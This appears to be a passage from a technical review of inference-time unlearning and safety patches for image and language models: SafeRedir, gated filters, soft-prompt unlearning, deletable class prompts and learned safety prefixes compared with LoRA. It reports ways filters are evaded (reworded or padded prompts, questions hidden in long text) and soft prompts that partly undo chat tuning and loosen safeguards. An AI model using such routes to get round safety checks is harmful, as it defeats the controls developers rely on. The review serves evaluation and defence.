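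After an alarm, a small network predicts three things for each token: a direction Δ, a strength α between 0 and 1, and a mask m that is near 0 for harmless words. If p is the token's embedding and ‖p‖ its length, the new embedding is

p + c × α × m × ‖p‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where c is a fixed factor, 1.5 for nudity and 2 for the other targets. Suppose an embedding has length 10, α is 0.6 and c is 1.5. A token with m = 1 moves by 9, nearly its whole length, while a token with m = 0.1 moves by 0.9. SafeRedir keeps the new embeddings for a set number of steps before the detector runs again.

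The network learns from 600 pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "a naked woman on a beach" and "a well-clothed woman on a beach". Half of the pairs contain adversarial wording. The difference between the two prompts' embeddings is the target for the shift, and the tokens that differ most are the target for the mask. SafeRedir needs no reference model because the safe prompt shows what the output should be.

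### SafeRedir against weight editing

The next table compares SafeRedir with five methods that change or add weights inside the generator. "Removal" is the percentage of pictures in which automatic detectors no longer found the target. "People kept" is the percentage of pictures that still showed a person after nudity was removed, compared with 96.56 for the original model. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, first for I2P, whose wording is less explicit, and then for MMA.

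| Method | Nudity removed | Van Gogh removed | Churches removed | People kept | I2P failures | MMA failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.85 | 90.96 | 65.40 | 78.96 | 11.50 | 5.87 |
| UCE | 92.69 | 41.84 | 70.20 | 83.44 | 8.92 | 38.67 |
| MACE | 99.35 | 71.60 | 83.20 | 90.24 | 3.99 | 2.40 |
| Receler | 99.25 | 95.40 | 85.40 | 60.96 | 6.81 | 27.57 |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.96 | 97.10 | 86.40 | 77.28 | 1.88 | 1.03 |
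| SafeRedir | 99.84 | 97.00 | 96.80 | 95.60 | 0.70 | 1.73 |

SafeRedir removes about as much nudity as the best weight-editing methods, and people disappear from far fewer of its pictures. Its clearest lead in removal is on churches. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, is the closest competitor when users rephrase their requests, but people disappear from more than a fifth of its pictures.

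Liu, Chen and colleagues also checked how well the pictures kept the rest of the scene by comparing them with the original model's pictures for the safe version of each prompt. SafeRedir changed the match between picture and text by 6.68 per cent for nudity and 5.72 per cent for Van Gogh, less than any other method. For churches, UCE changed it less, by 5.83 per cent against SafeRedir's 6.83. On harmless prompts, SafeRedir had the best image quality among the nudity-removal methods and was competitive for the other two targets.

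The module takes up 50 megabytes and adds less than 1.5 per cent to generation time. It also removed at least 94.4 per cent of each target when used with six related versions of Stable Diffusion, without further training.

### Detection and redirection in SafeRedir

Removal alone would not justify SafeRedir's redirection, because a system that returned a blank picture after each alarm would also remove nearly all nudity. The benefit of redirection is what remains in the picture, and the team's ablations give evidence about this. FID measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, so lower is better.

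| Version | Nudity removed | People kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.84 | 95.60 | 45.57 |
| No mask | 87.84 | 95.28 | 40.62 |
| No learned strength | 99.87 | 5.76 | 259.49 |
| No noisy sample as input | 52.24 | 79.92 | 105.60 |
| No prompt embedding as input | 67.97 | 50.08 | 140.22 |

Without the learned strength, removal was marginally better, but people almost vanished from the pictures. This version behaves much like the blank-picture system.

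Even with a good detector, removal also depends on the strength of the redirection. In an earlier design test, the learned shift removed 60.4 per cent of nudity without scaling and 99.87 per cent at three times the strength, but tripling it also worsened FID from 109 to 201. It is less clear whether the mask helps. Leaving it out of the full system reduced removal, but adding it in the design test, at a fixed strength of 2, also reduced removal, from 96.8 to 92.4 per cent.

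The rows for missing inputs do not separate the effect on detection from the effect on redirection, because both use the same internal representation. A cleaner test would keep the full detector and remove the inputs only from redirection.

### Storing a description of the forgotten subject

A gate has to recognise the subject that the system is supposed to forget, so its owner must store some description of that subject. ECO's gate for TOFU learned from the entire forget set. *ICCU* (2026), which tests filters under a growing series of deletion requests, includes a baseline in which a language model screens each question. The model's prompt names every forgotten author. With real people, that prompt would list everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

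A trained classifier is harder to read than a list, but anyone who can query it can test names one at a time. *GUARD* (2025) makes the classifier smaller by feeding it the frozen model's own internal representation of the prompt, but it still needs labelled examples of the forgotten subject, as do gated activation edits. This is a minor drawback for hazardous knowledge, because a classifier that recognises questions about dangerous biology does not answer them, but it may defeat the purpose of a request to erase personal data.

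The description also has to cover the ways people will ask for the material. ECO's gate made no errors on TOFU, but Liu, Wang and colleagues had trained it on the same forget questions they tested. It missed 1.5 per cent of questions when they were reworded, and 7.5 per cent when they included added text of the kind used to get round safeguards. Training on synthetic variations reduced these rates to 0.5 and 1.75 per cent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested gated activation edits and found that paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference to its gate.

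Long prompts are another weakness of ECO's gate, which normally reads only the first or last part of a prompt. A user can therefore hide a question between two stretches of neutral text. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest checking the prompt in overlapping pieces and flagging it if any piece looks suspicious. This catches hidden questions but raises more false alarms. If errors were independent, a gate that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of short texts would wrongly flag nearly 5 per cent of harmless documents split into ten pieces.

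## Soft prompts that withhold facts or reverse chat tuning

ECO and SafeRedir both need a separate model to recognise the forgotten subject, but a soft prompt can work without one. The owner places the same few learned vectors before every input. In the frozen model's attention step, how much a vector affects a word depends on the word, so one vector can strongly affect a sentence about a certain actor and barely affect other sentences.

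### Training the vectors

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, describe the usual procedure. The developer chooses a number of vectors, k, each with the same dimension d as the model's embeddings. The vectors can start as random numbers or as copies of the embeddings of real words. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Put the k vectors in front of the embeddings of a training text. If the text has n tokens, this gives k + n rows of d numbers.
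2. Run the frozen model on these rows and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back through the model to the first k rows, and change only those.

The result is k × d learned numbers, or 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 for 30 vectors and Llama 2 7B.

Lester and colleagues used soft prompts to teach Google's T5 models language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on the largest model, which has 11 billion weights, but fell short on smaller ones. Lengthening the prompt beyond 20 vectors brought only marginal gains, and the largest model did well with just one. Unlearning differs from these tasks because the same vectors have to change some answers and preserve the rest.

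### A soft prompt for unlearning

SPUL, a method from June 2024, was an early attempt at this. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2025), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, train the vectors to minimise

L_f + α·L_r + β·L_KL.

- **L_f** is the cross-entropy between the model's answer to a forget example and a generic label such as "neutral", "unknown" or "none", picked at random from a short list.
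- **L_r** is the cross-entropy between the model's answer to a retain example and the correct label.
- **L_KL** is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on a retain example with and without the soft prompt.

The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each full data set, so that the model learned both the forget set and the retain set. SST-2 consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and its forget set was 1,425 reviews that mention certain people. For Yelp, the team grouped the reviews by meaning and chose some of the groups as the forget set, 5,081 reviews in all. The last data set combined 900 biosecurity questions from WMDP, which the model should forget, with 12,679 general science questions from SciQ, which it should retain.

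The table gives accuracy on test examples outside the training data, first for retained and then for forgotten material. Gradient difference and NPO change all the model's weights. ARC-Challenge is a separate set of science questions, which the team used to test models that had unlearned the WMDP questions.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | SciQ / WMDP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 95.57 / 96.07 | 98.42 / 98.76 | 91.80 / 62.73 | 61.69 |
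| Gradient difference | 94.43 / 11.31 | 97.76 / 80.90 | 90.00 / 22.25 | 41.72 |
| NPO with retain loss | 95.47 / 2.95 | 96.37 / 61.13 | 84.00 / 0.80 | 29.18 |
| Soft prompt | 94.93 / 16.07 | 89.63 / 60.23 | 89.70 / 3.22 | 61.95 |

On SST-2, NPO does better than the soft prompt on both counts. The soft prompt's best result is on the science questions, where it suppresses nearly all correct answers about biosecurity and leaves the ARC-Challenge score intact, while both weight-based methods in the table lower that score sharply. However, ARC-Challenge and the retain set both consist of multiple-choice science questions, so the score is weak evidence of how the prompt would affect a request to write a letter or a computer program.

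Unlearning was hardest on Yelp, where errors on retained reviews rose from 1.6 to 10.4 per cent and the model still classified 60 per cent of the forgotten reviews correctly. Bhaila and colleagues attribute the incomplete forgetting to the length of the reviews, which gives the model more context. This fits the finding that a prefix has less influence when the text after it is long. The forget set may also have been harder to recognise, because a group of reviews with similar meanings is less clearly defined than a list of names.

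### Below the level of ignorance

Bhaila and colleagues treat lower accuracy on forgotten material as better, but a retrained model would not score so low, as with the random CIFAR-10 images. The fine-tuned model correctly classified 95.57 per cent of the other unseen film reviews, and a retrained model would probably do about as well on reviews that mention the chosen people. The study has no retraining baseline, but the soft prompt's 16.07 per cent is almost certainly far below what a retrained model would score.

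The same is true of the biosecurity questions. Chance is 25 per cent, and Llama 2 scored 23.59 per cent on the test questions before the team fine-tuned it. With the soft prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 3.22 per cent, which is possible only because it usually gives none of the four answers. In effect, the prompt makes the model decline questions on a topic.

Like the fixed replies in the ECO tests, this reveals what the owner wanted forgotten, so it suits hazardous knowledge better than a deletion request. A plot of the model's internal representations supports this concern, because the forget examples form their own cluster when the soft prompt is in place. Bhaila and colleagues argue from the same plot that an attacker would struggle to tell whether a particular forgotten review had been in the training data, though they did not run such an attack. They may be right about individual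 reviews, but the cluster still reveals the subject that was forgotten.

### Loss weights, length and cost

Bhaila and colleagues varied the loss weights α and β on SST-2, using a soft prompt of 30 vectors. With β at 0.5, raising α from 0.1 to 1 increased test accuracy from 93.01 to 94.93 per cent on retained reviews, but also from 11.15 to 16.07 per cent on forgotten ones.

The KL term mattered mainly when α was small. With α at 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased retain accuracy from 89.50 to 93.01 per cent, while with α at 1 the gain was only 0.71 points. This is probably because the fine-tuned model already gave the correct label for 99.89 per cent of the retain examples in the training data, so L_r and L_KL had nearly the same target. Raising β to 1 lowered retain accuracy at every value of α, in one case by more than 8 points, which is odd because the term is meant to protect those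 answers. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

The team also tried prompts of 10 to 50 vectors. Retain accuracy hardly changed, and forgetting was best with 30. Longer prompts may need more training.

The number of examples had a larger effect. With a quarter of the forget set, about 356 reviews, the model classified 39.84 per cent of the forgotten test reviews correctly, compared with 17.38 per cent with the full set and the same settings. The method therefore seems better suited to a topic with hundreds of examples than to one person's handful of reviews. It also worked better on a larger model, Llama 2 13B, where accuracy on forgotten test reviews fell to 7.38 per cent and retain accuracy was 95.50 per cent.

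Soft prompts take less memory to train than weight-based methods, but not less time. The team could train one for Llama 2 13B on graphics cards with 40 gigabytes of memory, which were too small for the weight-based methods. For Llama 2 7B, the paper gives the number of learned values as 1.19 million, which is about ten times 30 × 4,096 but still less than 0.02 per cent of the weights. One pass through the SST-2 training data took about 17 minutes, roughly the same as for the weight-based methods that also train on the retain set. The soft prompt was trained for ten passes and gradient difference for one, so the soft prompt took nearly three hours in total.

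### Counting vectors as a measure of distance

SPUL fixes the number of vectors and asks how well the model forgets. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns this round and uses the number of vectors to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour. If L(n) is the loss after training a soft prompt of n vectors, the conditional distance to the behaviour is

the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T,

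where T is the loss that counts as success. Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for conditional saturation, the point at which another vector no longer lowers the loss by a meaningful amount.

Some behaviours can be elicited with only a few soft-prompt vectors. Four were enough to make a Pythia model with 70 million weights repeat a one-token string almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.0004 compared with 19.1 for the unprompted model. On recorded chess games, the same model's loss kept falling until the prompt had about 512 vectors. Even a larger model prompted with 1,024 vectors struggled to produce legal moves, which suggests that much of the improvement came from imitating the notation.

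### Returning a chat model to plain text prediction

A newly pre-trained language model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it on conversations to make it answer as an assistant. Nordby tested whether a soft prompt could reverse this fine-tuning in the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. He trained the prompt's vectors to predict ordinary web text from the RedPajama v2 collection.

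A soft prompt can also lower the loss by adapting a model to this collection of text, which has nothing to do with chat tuning. As a control, Nordby trained soft prompts for the original TinyLlama on the same text. The gap in the table is the difference between the two losses, and the last column gives the share of the original gap that has closed.

| Vectors | Loss, original model | Loss, chat model | Gap | Gap closed |
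|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 | – |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 | 54% |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 | 37% |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 | 61% |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 | 64% |

Adding four vectors improves both models and closes just over a third of the loss gap between them. Without the control, four vectors would seem to reverse the fine-tuning completely, because they bring the chat model's loss below the unprompted original's 2.3097. The 54 per cent for a single vector is not a real recovery, because that vector made both models worse and harmed the original more.

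With 64 vectors, about a third of the gap remains. Going from 16 to 64 vectors closes very little of it, so adding more seems unlikely to help much. But Nordby lacked the computing power to train to convergence on most tasks, and longer training might have closed more of the gap.

The original gap was also tiny, at 0.0245, which means that the chat model gave the correct next token about 2.4 per cent less probability, on average, than the original model did. Chat tuning had barely changed how well the model predicted web text, so this loss is a poor measure of how the model responds to users.

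Nordby's sample outputs show more of the chat behaviour. One prompt asked how to tell someone that you forgot their birthday. The soft-prompted chat model wrote an unrelated conversation in which an assistant suggested projects for high-school students. The soft-prompted original model produced a help page about buying an online shop. In general, the chat model remained far more likely to write dialogue than the original. The training text contained few formatted conversations, so training did little to make the vectors suppress dialogue.

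The soft prompt did change the assistant's character. After a malicious system message, the chat model without the soft prompt listed the best things about General Electric, while the soft-prompted model wrote a sarcastic rant about Goldman Sachs executives. Nordby found the soft-prompted model much more willing to behave questionably, but these are selected examples, and he did not measure how often it did so.

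### How deep the fine-tuning went

Nordby concludes that the partial reversal supports the idea that fine-tuning is often shallow. The prompt consists of 64 vectors, each with 2,048 numbers like TinyLlama's own embeddings. At 16 bits per number, it takes up about 262 kilobytes, far too little to store a general ability to predict web text. That ability must still have been in the chat model's weights.

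*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures adaptation in bits. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score using that model's weights. No one can compute this length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from a language model.

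They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes chat tuning. Pre-trained models could already perform well, but reaching their best results typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same performance. On these tasks, post-training mostly made existing abilities easier to reach, which can still matter a great deal in practice.

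A small number of vectors is weaker evidence than it may seem, however, because soft prompts can supply a lot of information themselves. One TinyLlama vector can hold about 33,000 bits, compared with only 15 for an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) used one to ten vectors to make a model output random strings of more than 400 characters. In the coin-tossing experiments of *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, soft prompts even made untrained networks with random weights predict well.

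*Representational Inertia* (2026) offers evidence that does not depend on learned vectors. It reports that fine-tuned models returned to unwanted earlier behaviour when their later layers received activations from the base model.

It is also unclear whether ordinary text could have the same effect as Nordby's vectors. Bailey and colleagues found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. In his post about the study, also called *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby warns that a behaviour may still be accessible even if no soft prompt has produced it.

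In the TinyLlama experiment, chat tuning left the model's older ability to predict text almost intact, and a small input recovered much of what the model had lost. The assistant's habits did not disappear, so the experiment does not show that an input can cancel everything fine-tuning added.

### Prompts that developers can delete later

In *Pre-Forgettable Models*, Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025) plan for forgetting before training starts. They give each class its own soft prompt, and the classifier is supposed to recognise a class only when its prompt is present. To make the classifier forget a class, the owner deletes that prompt.

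Suppose the classifier is learning eight types of blood cell, and the training image shows a platelet. The first loss term, L_learn, trains the classifier to answer "platelet" when the input includes the platelet prompt and a random selection of other prompts in random order. The second, L_unlearn, trains it to give all eight types the same probability, 12.5 per cent, when the platelet prompt is missing. The full loss is L_learn + λ·L_unlearn, where λ sets the weight of the second term.

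After one prompt was deleted, accuracy on the remaining blood-cell types was 97.61 per cent with the full method, but 66.73 per cent when the selection of prompts was not varied.

The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes and then on the deleted ones. The first three data sets contain medical images, and the last contains city sounds. Chance is the accuracy of random guessing among all the original classes.

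| Data set | Chance | One class deleted | Half deleted | All but one deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 12.5 | 97.61 / 10.54 | 98.43 / 12.74 | 99.27 / 16.22 |
| Skin lesions | 14.3 | 85.14 / 18.84 | 87.52 / 16.00 | 96.09 / 19.82 |
| Abdominal organs | 9.1 | 82.19 / 7.69 | 86.62 / 7.72 | 98.51 / 11.80 |
| City sounds | 10.0 | 87.98 / 19.90 | 91.49 / 14.87 | 96.97 / 15.27 |

Accuracy is mostly close to chance on the deleted classes and hardly drops on the remaining ones. A standard classifier with the same architecture scored 98.60 per cent on blood cells, 85.99 on skin lesions and 79.77 on organs. But when the team deleted one blood-cell class at a time, accuracy on the deleted class averaged 10.54 per cent with a spread of 11.38 points, so the classifier must still have recognised some deleted classes more often than chance.

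LMEraser, which retrains parts of the system after each request, removed the deleted class more completely. After one deletion, its accuracy on that class was at most 0.13 per cent on the three medical data sets. But it needed ten passes of retraining, and its accuracy on the remaining organs was 62.86 per cent, compared with 82.19 per cent for the deletable prompts.

Hendrix and colleagues also report that a membership-inference attack succeeded in at most 0.12 per cent of cases. That test is not very informative, because the attack succeeded in at most 0.32 per cent of cases against another method in the comparison that still classified 68 to 75 per cent of the deleted images correctly.

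Besides the prompts, training changes the final classification layer and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the layers of the large, frozen pre-trained network. All classes share the classification layer and the adapters, which stay in place after the owner deletes a prompt. Hendrix and colleagues tested an attack that uses the prompts without the adapters, and accuracy on blood cells fell to 11.74 per cent. The more relevant attack would keep the adapters and train a new prompt for the deleted class. If a few labelled images were enough to restore recognition, that would mean the adapters had kept much of what the prompt was supposed to hold. The team did not try this, so the results show that deleting a prompt disables an ability, but not that it erases the underlying information.

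The design also works only on whole classes. Hendrix and colleagues mention that a disease's prompt might be deleted because a patient asks for their data to be removed, but this would disable recognition of that disease for everyone, and the patient's images would still have influenced the shared adapters.

Deleting prompts does not help the owner of a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Such a model shows the unwanted behaviour without any special prompt, so there is no prompt to delete. Adding class prompts afterwards would not make the behaviour depend on them, because the frozen weights would still produce it without them. The owner would have to train the model to stop responding without the right prompt, which means changing its weights or adding new ones. An ordinary model can only be given a SPUL-style prompt. If a software fault drops that prompt, the behaviour returns,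 whereas losing a prompt in the deletable design switches an ability off.

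## A learned safety prefix compared with LoRA fine-tuning

Vendors update language models only occasionally, so customers may run a version with a known fault until the next release. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that vendors send out a "safety policy patch" between releases. The patch is a soft prompt of 50 learned vectors that the customer's software places before every input. For Llama 2 7B, it contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003 per cent of the model's weight count. The patch has no gate, so it affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

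### Two stages of training

Training requires a safer reference model, such as an existing, less toxic version of the same model. The vectors start as copies of the embeddings of a short instruction, such as "Generate fair and unbiased responses".

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The team collects the reference model's replies to the training prompts and adjusts the vectors so that the frozen model gives those replies a higher probability.

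The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for training a model on pairs of replies. Each pair has a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l to the same prompt x. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)) ] ).

Here π is the model being trained (the frozen model with its prefix), and π₀ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues call π₀ the reference model, but it is not the safer model that supplies the preferred replies. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss is low when training has multiplied the probability of the preferred reply by a larger factor than that of the rejected reply.

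In an invented example, the prompt is "The neighbour's dog barked all night, so I". The preferred continuation is "asked them to keep it indoors", and the rejected one is "hope somebody poisons the filthy thing". At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and cuts that of the rejected one to a quarter, the expression in square brackets becomes log 8, or 2.08. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59.

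The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred continuation became half as probable and the rejected one a sixteenth as probable. The lost probability would then go to other continuations, which might not make sense. This may be why DPO alone made the text less fluent. It lowered toxicity but sharply raised perplexity, which measures how badly another model, here Llama 2 7B, predicts the text. Fluent text usually has low perplexity. Supervised fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level. After that stage, the model ranked the two continuations in a pair correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Using both stages gave low toxicity with a smaller loss of fluency than DPO alone.

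### What LoRA changes

The usual lightweight way to fine-tune a model is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so they contain only 131,072 numbers in total. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the owner can keep the small matrices separate or add BA to W₀ permanently. In both cases, LoRA changes the calculation inside the layers, whereas a prefix changes only the input to the first layer.

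LoRA is also far more common. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined the settings of 49,982 lightweight fine-tunings on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 48,007 used LoRA and 640 used ordinary soft prompts.

### Toxic continuations

For toxicity, Arif and colleagues used the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. They trained on 1,079 openings and tested on 120 others, with 25 continuations for each. The toxic rate is the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation, according to Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. One baseline replaced the learned vectors with a written safety instruction.

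| Model | Original | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Reference model | Perplexity, original → prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.67 → 10.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.04 → 14.40 |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.09 → 12.55 |

On Llama 2 and Aya, the prefix did better than the reference model it learned from. This is possible because each preferred reply was the least toxic of 25 from the reference model, and DPO also pushes the model away from toxic replies. But Perspective scores were used both to select the training pairs and to grade the test, so some of the gain may come from fitting the peculiarities of Perspective's scoring.

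The effect carried over to ATTAQ, a set of prompts that the team did not train on. The prefix lowered the toxic rate there from between 75 and 84 per cent to 5.8 per cent for Llama 2, 17.5 per cent for Llama 3 and 0 per cent for Aya. All three rates were lower than those of the reference models.

The prefix barely changed the Llama models' general knowledge. MMLU accuracy went from 45.7 to 45.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 66.0 to 65.9 per cent for Llama 3. Aya's accuracy fell from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent, and its accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 per cent.

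The exact toxic rates deserve some caution because they vary between experiments. For Llama 2 with a toxicity prefix, the paper reports 12.5 per cent in the main test, which used 25 continuations per prompt, and 18.3 per cent in a test that used only five. The rate was 43 per cent in the experiments on combining prefixes, which also used 25. Using fewer continuations should lower the rate, so it doesn't explain the 18.3 per cent figure. Changing the random seed moved the rate by less than one point, so the gaps probably reflect differences between the prefixes or the training runs.

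### Gendered language and harmful requests

To measure gender bias, the team gave models openings such as "My friend likes collecting, and". The first measure is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word, such as "she" or "his". The second compares the probabilities of female and male words as the next token. If these are 0.02 and 0.08, for example, the imbalance is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. As reference models, the team used versions it had fine-tuned to avoid gendered words and balance these probabilities.

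| Model | Gendered sentences, original → prefix | Imbalance, original → prefix | Imbalance, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 1% | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B | 31% → 0% | 0.64 → 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Vicuna 13B | 33% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.14 |

A written instruction changed neither measure by more than 0.01. The prefix eliminated nearly all gendered words, and perplexity rose by 0.6 to 2.0. But in Vicuna 13B the underlying imbalance hardly changed, so the model still favoured one gender even though its text no longer showed it.

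The sample outputs suggest another drawback of the prefix, stock answers that ignore details of the prompt. With the prefix, Vicuna 7B completed "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" in almost the same words. Both completions described a sociable friend who enjoys travel, and neither mentioned the colour or collecting. A stock answer like this scores well on the bias measures, with little penalty in perplexity.

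To test responses to harmful requests, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions, which made them too compliant. The reference models had the same starting point but were trained to refuse. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, the compliant models gave unsafe replies 68 to 70 per cent of the time. A written instruction reduced this to between 28.1 and 57.4 per cent. The learned prefix reduced it to zero for all three models, the same rate as the reference models.

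A model that refused every request would also score zero. Arif and colleagues trained the refusal prefix on harmful prompts and safe refusals, without a retain set of harmless requests, and they do not report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. The MMLU tests used toxicity prefixes, so they don't show whether the refusal prefix causes such refusals. Perplexity rose from about 2.3 to about 9, and each patched model's value matches the reference model's to four decimal places. Identical refusals would produce that result, but the printed examples differ by a word or two, so the table may contain a copying error.

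### Fewer learned numbers for slightly less safety

Arif and colleagues compared the prefix with LoRA only on toxicity, using Llama 2 7B. Both methods used the same data and the same two training stages. Toxicity in the table is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. The original model scored about 0.78.

| Method | Learned numbers | Training hours | Added cost at inference | Toxicity | Reduction |
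|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 2.32 | 24.0% | 0.21 | 73.08% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 | 22.5% | 0.24 | 69.23% |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.70 | 2.5% | 0.24 | 69.23% |

The team describes this as a modest loss of safety in return for about 200 times fewer parameters, but that ratio depends heavily on the LoRA rank. LoRA at rank 1 matched the prefix exactly with about 12 times as many parameters. Stored at 16 bits per number, the rank 1 adapter would take up 5 megabytes, compared with 4.71 for the prefix file and about 13,000 for the whole model, so a vendor could easily ship either the adapter or the prefix. Training time fell by only about a quarter relative to rank 16.

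The difference in running time is also avoidable. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA adds no delay once the owner adds BA to the original weights, so the 24 per cent figure presumably applies to matrices that are kept separate. A prefix always adds 50 positions to the input. If the vendor is willing to ship changed weights, merged LoRA is the faster option.

Toxicity depends more on the prefix's settings than on the choice between the two methods. With 10, 50 and 100 vectors, toxicity was about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.14, so the longest prefix did better than LoRA at rank 16. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 with 50 vectors halved toxicity to about 0.12, but perplexity rose from 10.8 to 13.2. At a β of 0.7, perplexity passed 14 with little further gain in safety. These results are the reverse of what the theory behind DPO suggests, since a larger β should hold the model closer to π₀. The comparison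 with LoRA does not include perplexity, so it is unclear which method gives less toxic text at equal fluency.

Starting the vectors from an instruction instead of random numbers raised the share of prompts that produced no toxic continuation from 34 to 82 per cent.

A comparison at equal size favours soft prompts more clearly. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) describes a way to avoid running a guard model, a second language model that checks each reply and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. The researchers trained 100 vectors to reproduce the two models' combined behaviour, which is to keep the original reply when the guard approves it and refuse otherwise. The approved replies act as a retain set, which the refusal prefix lacked.

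With the same number of parameters, the soft prompt made Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights safer than LoRA did at all seven learning rates, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. It added less than 10 per cent to the computation on the larger model, while a guard model roughly doubles it. The prompt did reduce some ability, lowering accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 52.5 to 48.5 per cent. Together, the two studies suggest that soft prompts work better than LoRA when both have very few parameters, and that LoRA catches up once it has more.

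Soft prompts can also reduce safety without being trained to do so. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on harmless conversations. LoRA generally preserved or improved safety, while soft prompts more often reduced it and gave more variable results. A customer who adds a soft prompt for a business task could therefore weaken the model's safeguards.

### Several prefixes at once

A vendor with several faults to fix might train a prefix for each and concatenate them. Arif and colleagues conclude that simple concatenation can combine prefixes, but their results show strong interference. In their closest test of this, they froze a toxicity prefix and trained a bias prefix to follow it, drawing half of the training samples from the toxicity task to help preserve the first fix. They also tried averaging two separately trained prefixes, and training a single prefix on one task and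 then the other while again mixing in samples from the first.

| Llama 2 7B with | Toxic rate | Gendered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity prefix | 43% | 70% |
| Bias prefix | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
| Two prefixes in a row | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix trained on both tasks | 58% | 3% |

Adding the second prefix nearly doubled the toxic rate, from 43 to 83 per cent, and the pair also did worse on bias than the bias prefix alone. This is unsurprising, because each user token divides its attention between the two prefixes, and the second prefix's vectors also depend on the first's. The bias prefix alone seems to solve both problems, but its output on the toxicity prompts became highly repetitive.

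Training one prefix on both tasks worked better, but it stopped working well when the team added refusal of harmful requests as a third task. The model then gave safe replies to 94 per cent of harmful requests, up from 10 per cent with no prefix, but the toxic rate rose back to 85 per cent. With three prefixes in a row, the model gave safe replies to 100 per cent of harmful requests, and the toxic rate was 93 per cent.

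Ordinary software updates can also bring back old bugs, so developers rerun old tests before each release. *SURE* proposes a similar check for language models, in which reviewers compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of safety prompts. The check is needed because an update can improve the overall score while reintroducing failures that an earlier version had suppressed. For prefixes, a vendor would need to repeat this check for every combination that customers might install.

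### How well the software analogy fits

A prefix is easy to distribute and withdraw. Customers download a few megabytes instead of 13 gigabytes, and deleting the prefix restores the original model exactly. LoRA is almost as convenient. The owner can subtract the update BA to recover the old weights, and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats LoRA adapters as plug-and-play safety modules.

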